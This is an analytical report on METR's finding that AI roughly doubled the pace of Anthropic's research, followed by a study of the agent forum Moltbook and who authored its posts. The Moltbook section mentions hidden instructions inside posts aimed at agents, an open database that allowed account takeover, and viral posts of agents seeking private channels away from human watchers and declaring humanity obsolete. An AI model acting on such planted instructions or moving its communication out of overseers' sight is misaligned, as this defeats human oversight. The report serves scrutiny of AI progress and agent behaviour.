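METR did the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his site thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the material Anthropic supplied: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, headcounts, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

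Anthropic withheld a few items from METR. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR still got more access than it had expected, but that it did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

The public part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the day most Anthropic employees got access to the model, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. Three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

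METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so by METR's ratio the earlier trend would have been about 15. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

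The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, although several other choices also affect the result.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend partly on which models are included. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

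The estimate also depends on how hard one assumes the benchmark tasks to be relative to one another. An index of ability has no natural unit, so the size of a gain near the top depends on the assumed differences in difficulty between the hardest tasks. When METR varied this assumption, the estimated acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone are not enough to tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

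Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord the strongest. As she explains it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted to scores from before and after such a jump overstates the underlying pace of progress. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

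dprkay tried a similar fit, with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and got 1.63. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models on their own could support a story in which Mythos was a single step and nothing else changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule that story out, because their scores continue along the steeper line.

| Reading of the scores | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
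|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| A jump at Mythos, as Ord reads it | 1.4 times |

Ord and dprkay dispute only the size of the acceleration, since both of their figures fall within METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez adds that METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and that nearly every version gave a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

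The index may still exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. The speed-up also looks smaller when measured against Anthropic's rivals instead of its own past, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up.

The index also covers tasks that a program can grade, so Salvaggio's doubt about whether skill at such tasks carries over to the rest of research applies to it. But METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

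### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out growth in Anthropic's training compute as an alternative explanation for the change. That compute was already growing before October 2025, and its growth had not sped up enough to explain the change.

METR's subjective estimate for October 2026 is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast.

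Some of the support comes from interviews. In one that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that colleagues now test far more ideas because AI saves them the day or two of programming that each idea used to need. Another said that people had found promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. But a third said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. Rodriguez also points to the timing, since the faster trend began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

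The best alternative explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and now includes a response to METR. In 2024, OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary, public index then began rising roughly twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way in 2024, but they did in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same change in training later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as the original trend, and they are not.

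Epoch AI has found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on several measures of ability, and that progress on those measures became two to three times as fast. A new training method can therefore produce a change of this size.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. OpenAI's history weakens this argument because, on nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and coding agents could not have started it. The public evidence therefore fits a late change in training methods about as well as it fits the view that AI is now the main cause.

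#### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and Rodriguez writes that researchers have noticed early contributions of this kind in several parts of the training process. This is evidence of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense but not in the strong one. People still direct the research, and a single doubling of the rate of progress does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. However, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further.

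METR also looked for limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data, and found none likely to stop further progress within twelve months. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its present view. It still concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

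### What the redactions do to the finding

The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any information not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

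Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

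That is a real trade-off, but it leaves the public with evidence closer to expert testimony than to a reproducible result. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

There are reasons to take the testimony seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not trying to confirm an existing belief. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. METR has also criticised Anthropic. In its May 2026 review of the company's previous risk report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

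Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the one it could publish. This may well be METR's view, but METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would persuade a sceptic that the true figure is 2 and not 1.3. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

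### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters because Anthropic has made a doubling the trigger for extra precautions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the company's policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. The company can therefore reach the threshold before the doubling has happened.

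Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI assistance made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speedup was twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

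In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece published on the same day as the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

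Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications.

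Anthropic had planned to make its AI much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time it reached this point. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress, where the company stood under its policy, and new security measures.

Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the company has met its own definition. It adds less to METR's findings about the cause, because the policy requires only that AI automation be a plausible explanation.

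### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. These figures don't directly measure the pace of progress, though people often cite them as measures of acceleration.

| Figure | Latest value | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Who wrote the code | Whether the code led to better models |
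| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level, in spring 2026 | Volume of code | How much of research is coding |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February | Who leads the work, under human supervision | Whether the work goes faster |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026, by OpenAI's account | Ability to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | Whether OpenAI's models improve faster |

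In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from the volume of merged code how much coding agents speed up research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so an eightfold rise in merged code does not mean eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

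The assumption about the value of a line of code is the most obvious one to question. If agents use twice as many lines as people would for the same job, the real increase is fourfold. Some of the extra code may also be for small conveniences that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa's result is about individual researchers, and a company's models can improve more slowly than its researchers' output grows if experiments have to wait for chips.

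The share of research that Claude leads is closer to a measure of autonomy. It rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is too large a rise to dismiss as noise, even though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The share is weak evidence that research is getting faster, though. If Claude led 26% of projects and ran each at the pace of the person it replaced, the only gain in speed would come from freeing those people for other work.

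OpenAI's milestone is also a claim about ability. The trade site Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that the agents had still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Checking and correcting their work takes time, so a system can meet OpenAI's definition of an intern and still save users less time than the length of its tasks suggests.

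### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

One way to estimate AI's effect on research is to ask researchers how much faster it makes them. Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

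METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them with little effort. It had also found in an earlier experiment that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

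The slowdown finding is now out of date. In its February 2026 progress report, METR estimated from newer data that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the interval again included zero.

These results probably understate the benefit of AI, because many participants had stopped submitting tasks they did not want to do without it. The remaining tasks were disproportionately ones where AI helped little. The first trial's evidence that self-reports are unreliable has held up better than its estimate of AI's effect. The programmers in that trial were experts judging work they had just finished, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

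Survey results also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but a median gain of 3 times in speed. This difference makes sense, since people use a fast tool partly for low-value tasks. The respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

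Anthropic's fourfold figure from April 2026 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for staff who do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and holding meetings. The essay describes an effect that large as very unlikely. An engineer who writes code four times as fast might honestly answer "four" without meaning that all their work is four times as fast.

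#### Could the twelvefold figure be right?

Cotra thinks the twelvefold gain may be closer to the truth than it seems. She works backwards from METR's doubling. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and growth in compute has not accelerated. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and its cause.

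Progress in algorithms depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that only labour has accelerated. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Her final estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is about ten times as much labour. She compares this to a world in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside.

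This is a useful correction to the idea that doubling progress requires only doubling productivity. The match with the polls is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate varies so much with its assumptions that it could have matched many possible poll results. If labour had a weight of one-third in research instead of one-half, the same reasoning would give a required productivity gain of 8 to 27 times, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 times, the required gain is much smaller.

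Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That depends on the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain itself, and METR's comparison of two periods does not show that it is.

### Where agents still fall short

An AI that is close to doing research by itself should be able to answer a research question that has no public answer. Kirgis and co-authors tested this with *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so the answer cannot have been in its training data. That paper's authors then grade the agent's work.

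The agents worked on the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They completed all of the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an agent harshly for approaching their question differently. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. Still, the test is more demanding than a benchmark and more reliable than sending AI-written papers to overstretched reviewers. The result also fits METR's account of Anthropic well. If agents can build and run experiments but people must still decide which are worth running, AI should speed up research by assisting people long before it does research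 alone.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the forecast pace of progress by comparing forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. Many forecasts rest on METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete in real work at an 80% success rate are far shorter than these forecasts imply, and that from June to October 2026 their length grew much more slowly than predicted. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

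Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons do not describe daily work, but it is less clear that they count against METR's finding. Growth can fall short of a very steep forecast and still be faster than before, and a few months is a short time in which to judge a trend. The mix of tasks may also change, since people who trust an agent more will probably give it messier problems. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published any of comparable quality. Both his figures and METR's could be right, because they describe different companies and different kinds of work.

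METR has had related problems with its own measurements of public models. In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research, which they describe in the rest of the title as "getting harder to measure".

### Nordhaus's economic tests

All of this evidence comes from AI companies and the people who study them. The economist William Nordhaus instead asked what ordinary economic statistics should look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and was published in its final form in 2021.

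Some of Nordhaus's tests concern what people buy. Suppose information goods make up 5% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by about 4.4%. If people respond to falling prices by spending half of their money on information goods, growth rises to 26%. But if they still want food, housing and haircuts in much the same proportions, the fast sector stays small and growth remains modest. Nordhaus looked for a shift in spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, and found none on the scale that a singularity would need.

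Other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, companies will keep adding machines as they get cheaper. Capital owners' share of national income should then rise towards 100%, the capital stock should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should accelerate. In the American data, capital's share of income had risen, and computers and software had become a larger part of the capital stock, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of the tests were negative, and the indicators that moved in the predicted direction moved slowly. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

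Nordhaus's data end before today's language models existed, so his result is a baseline and doesn't cover 2026. His tests would also be slow to detect the kind of acceleration that METR reports. A company can double the pace at which its models improve while national productivity hardly changes, because other businesses first have to adopt the models and reorganise their work around them. If the acceleration does spread, the first of his signs to look for would be several years of rising productivity growth and a clear increase in capital's share of income.

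## What was Moltbook, and who wrote its posts?

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. As on Reddit, users post in topic-based communities, called "submolts", comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People may read the site, but only agents are meant to post. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, looking for ways to talk in private and threatening humanity, and Elon Musk called the site an early stage of the singularity. Any conclusion from such posts depends on whether the agents produced them unprompted or people requested or even wrote them.

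### How an agent takes part

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to a person's files and accounts, and it keeps the agent's character and memories in text files that the owner and the agent can edit. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes the main files: SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed record of its past, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule. The model rereads these files each session because it has no other memory of earlier ones.

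| Step | What happens | How a person can shape or write the text |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The owner installs OpenClaw and picks a language model | The choice of model affects the style and what the agent refuses to do |
| Persona | The owner writes the character file or keeps the default | The file can set beliefs, tone, topics and aims, including selling something |
| Registration | The owner gives the agent a sign-up link, and then claims the account with a public post on X | One person can register many agents |
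| Site instructions | The agent loads a file that Moltbook supplies | Moltbook's makers suggest topics |
| Check-in | The agent reads recent posts, and the model produces a post, a comment or nothing | The owner can order a post at any moment, and posts by others can contain hidden instructions |
| Posting | The agent sends its text to the site's API, an interface for programs | A person can send their own text through the same interface |

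*When Agents Talk (2026)* concludes that the owner determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. This is true when the owner writes a detailed persona, but other owners may have barely changed the default character file. The version Lewis found later in 2026 begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that wrote about its identity after reading this was not necessarily following its owner's instructions, but someone had still steered it towards the subject. Moltbook's own file suggested topics such as life as an agent, or something the agent had helped "your human" with that day.

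The claim on X proved only that the account had a human owner. At first, the site had no way to check whether an AI had written the text.

### How many agents were there?

Schlicht said that more than 37,000 agents had used the site in under a week and that over a million people had visited to watch them, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*. The number of registered agents soon reached 1.5 million, which became the headline figure.

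The count of 1.5 million agents is a poor measure of the community's size, because anyone could register accounts automatically and as fast as they liked. According to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. That would be a third of the total. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents, an average of 88 agents each.

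Researchers who downloaded the site's content found that far fewer agents had posted anything than had registered. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, counted 46,872 by 8 February. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 55,932 by 10 February. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 by 29 March, about 6% of the 2.8 million agents registered when Meta bought the site that month.

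| What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | End of January |
| Human owners of those agents | About 17,000 | End of January |
| Active agents (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 46,872 | Up to 8 February |
| Active agents (Li) | 55,932 | Up to 10 February |
| Registered agents | About 2.8 million | March |
| Active agents (*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*) | 175,036 | Up to 29 March |

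### The open database and the spam

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. Wiz had found the same flaw independently. Outsiders could read private messages and take over any account. They could also change existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook's team closed the gaps within hours, with Wiz's help. Wiz does not report that anyone used the flaw to forge a well-known post, but an agent's name on a post from the first few days is poor evidence that the agent wrote it.

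Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The ownership figures support this as a description of the registered accounts, but they don't show who wrote the posts. They may even count against the idea that people typed most of them, since someone with 88 agents is less likely to write every post by hand than someone with one.

Much of the content was repetitive or promotional. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 32.9% of the posts in their data had the same title and text as another post, and their filter rejected about half of all posts as low quality. People could also make money from attention to the site. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside it, rose by more than 1,800% within a day.

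The comments had a similar problem. According to Li, four accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. These made up about a third of the comments collected up to that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The best explanation is a script that worked through the posts in order, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator. Software sent the comments and may well have written them, but a person almost certainly started the campaign.

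### Can timing show who wrote a post?

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate those driven by humans from the agents' own. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks, but a person can intervene at any time. Posts at regular intervals should therefore come from agents running by themselves, and irregular ones suggest that a person intervened.

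The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. If every gap is four hours, the coefficient is 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still four hours, but the coefficient is about 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

| Coefficient of variation | Reading | Accounts | Share of classified accounts |
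|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify, so the study labels fewer than 10% of all active accounts as human-influenced and fewer than 3% as autonomous.

#### Why irregular posting need not mean a person

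The method assumes that an agent on a regular schedule will post regularly, but an agent can check the site and post nothing. Suppose an agent checks the site exactly every four hours, with nobody intervening, and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time. Its coefficient would be about 0.95, almost enough to count as human-influenced. The coefficient would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three out of four check-ins.

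Missing data have the same effect. Li describes the 226,938 posts in the study as the complete public record up to 10 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the site had about 717,541 posts when they collected their data, which end on 8 February. If a dataset includes a random third of the posts from a perfectly regular agent, the coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.8. The effect would be smaller if most of the missing posts came from accounts that are missing entirely.

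Human-directed accounts could also be misclassified as autonomous. A person can write posts and schedule them at regular intervals, or tell an agent to advertise something at every check-in. The accounts in the autonomous group also posted about 11 times a day, or roughly every two hours, which is more often than a four-hour schedule allows if each check-in brings one post. Some of these accounts may have been run by simple timers rather than by agents following Moltbook's instructions.

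#### The shutdown

The study's main support for its method comes from the security breach, after which Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access key. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as evidence that people were closely involved with the irregular accounts.

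That is a reasonable prediction to test, but the study's account of the shutdown is inconsistent. The study says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the dates it gives, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. It also counts 101 comments from the four spamming accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Elsewhere it says the regular agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the main finding.

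Even if irregular accounts did return first, this would mainly show that their owners noticed the restart sooner, and an owner might reconnect an agent and then leave it alone. Li had no posts of known authorship to check the method against, and found no significant link between an account's timing and how promotional its posts were. The study took under three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and Li warns in an author's note that errors may remain. The study gives good reason to doubt that most agents were simply following a fixed schedule, but it doesn't establish that people directed 55% of the classified accounts.

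#### Machine speed

Lewis uses timing to argue the opposite about some agents. In three case studies, Lewis claims that machine-like signatures rule out human puppeteering. The paper's examples of machine speed include an agent called Dominus, which posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type it.

Such speed shows that software sent the comments, since no person could have typed each one just before it appeared. But the software could have been a script sending prepared text, or an agent whose owner told it what to write about. Li treats very short gaps as a sign of spam scripts with human operators, so the two studies interpret similar evidence in opposite ways, and both interpretations are possible.

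Lewis argues more convincingly that agents that described Moltbook accurately must have drawn on something they had just read, such as the site's pages, their own files or a message from their owner. The site was too new for any language model available in the first week of February to have learned about it in training. This is evidence that agents were responding to their surroundings, although those surroundings would include any message from an owner.

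#### The limit on judging single posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that even a better detector could not determine whether an agent or its owner was behind an individual post, because a private instruction from the owner could have produced exactly the same text at the same time. The only partial exception is a response that follows an unexpected event too quickly for a person to have arranged it, though a slow response doesn't show who was behind it.

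This argument is convincing as long as the instructions stay private. Owners could partly resolve the question by publishing their agents' files and messages. The argument also allows judgements of probability, for example when the person behind an account has a product to sell.

### Where the famous posts came from

The joke religion was Crustafarianism. Its founding post, on 29 January, read "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Its website listed five principles, including that memory is sacred, the heartbeat is a prayer and context is consciousness. These are jokes about how OpenClaw works. According to Afisha Daily, one user said his agent invented the faith, built the website and began preaching while he slept.

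Li considers the religion human in origin, because the founding account posted at irregular times and the absurd humour looks like human creative writing. The second reason is weak, since language models can write absurd humour too. The owner's story is also weak evidence, because it rests on his word. An agent with a playful persona and broad permissions could have created most of the religion, in which case both the owner and the model contributed.

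According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the most widely shared posts showed agents apparently noticing that people were watching and proposing to move to private channels. More direct evidence of human involvement comes from Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who found that several of the most viral screenshots were either linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Li, who reports this, does not identify the screenshots, so the finding may not apply to every call for secrecy.

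The threats were manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. The earliest account Li found posting on this theme had a coefficient of 0.88, which is in the unclear range. Li still classes the theme as human-driven because it nearly vanished after the shutdown. The table shows the results for all six themes Li traced.

| Theme | Timing of the earliest account found | Fall in share of content after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
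|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

A theme's decline after the shutdown is not a reliable sign of human authorship. Talk of "my human", which the study attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell more steeply than talk of Crustafarianism. Themes can also fade because they are no longer new or because the mix of agents has changed.

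The keyword search for the earliest posts was also crude. The list for hostility included "humans are", which could appear in a friendly post, and the earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The first match may therefore not be the source of the posts that became famous.

TechRadar notes that CNBC reached a similar conclusion to Li's by other means, finding that posts appeared to result from explicit human direction each time. The evidence is strongest for the fabricated or promotional screenshots. Human prompting is likely but unproven for the religion and the manifestos, and no one has shown that any of the famous posts arose without it.

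### Meta's purchase and the later site

In February Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out. Before posting, a user had to solve an arithmetic puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person can. Critics pointed out that a person could give the puzzle to a language model.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to join its research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 16 March. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising their approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory". Meta's stated interest was in helping agents find and work with one another, and the purchase is not evidence of who wrote the posts. An internal message suggested that existing users might keep their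 access only temporarily, according to Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*.

The site stayed open, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, around 207,000 of them as "human-verified". The number of posts more than tripled between 8 February and 29 March, although Li had written that Moltbook had largely wound down by 6 February. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. Most of Moltbook's posts therefore appeared after the weeks when it was famous.

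## Did the agents on Moltbook learn from one another?

The main studies of Moltbook do not show that its agents learned from one another. The site's overall statistics resembled those of a human forum, but the agents seldom held conversations, and contact with other agents had little visible effect on what they posted. None of the studies measured whether an agent got better at any task.

### What the site had in common with human forums

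De Marzo, Marin and Garcia have the longest record, from 27 January to 6 October 2026. They compared it with earlier research on Reddit and Twitter and found several of the same regularities. Most posts drew few comments, but a few drew thousands. Each half-hour, a post's comments grew by a percentage roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, much as activity fades on Twitter.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. On the simplest curve that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia fitted, posts with more than 100 comments are about 17 times as common as posts with more than 1,000. A slightly different heavy-tailed curve fits the data better.

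Upvotes were also very unequal, though estimates of how unequal vary. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Wang and co-authors that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87, where 0 means every post gets the same number of upvotes and 1 means one post gets them all. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) calculates about 0.78 for 1.3 million posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) excludes spam and finds between 0.52 and 0.72, depending on the period. The 96.64% figure therefore describes one sample of posts, not the site in general.

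#### Why heavy tails do not show social behaviour

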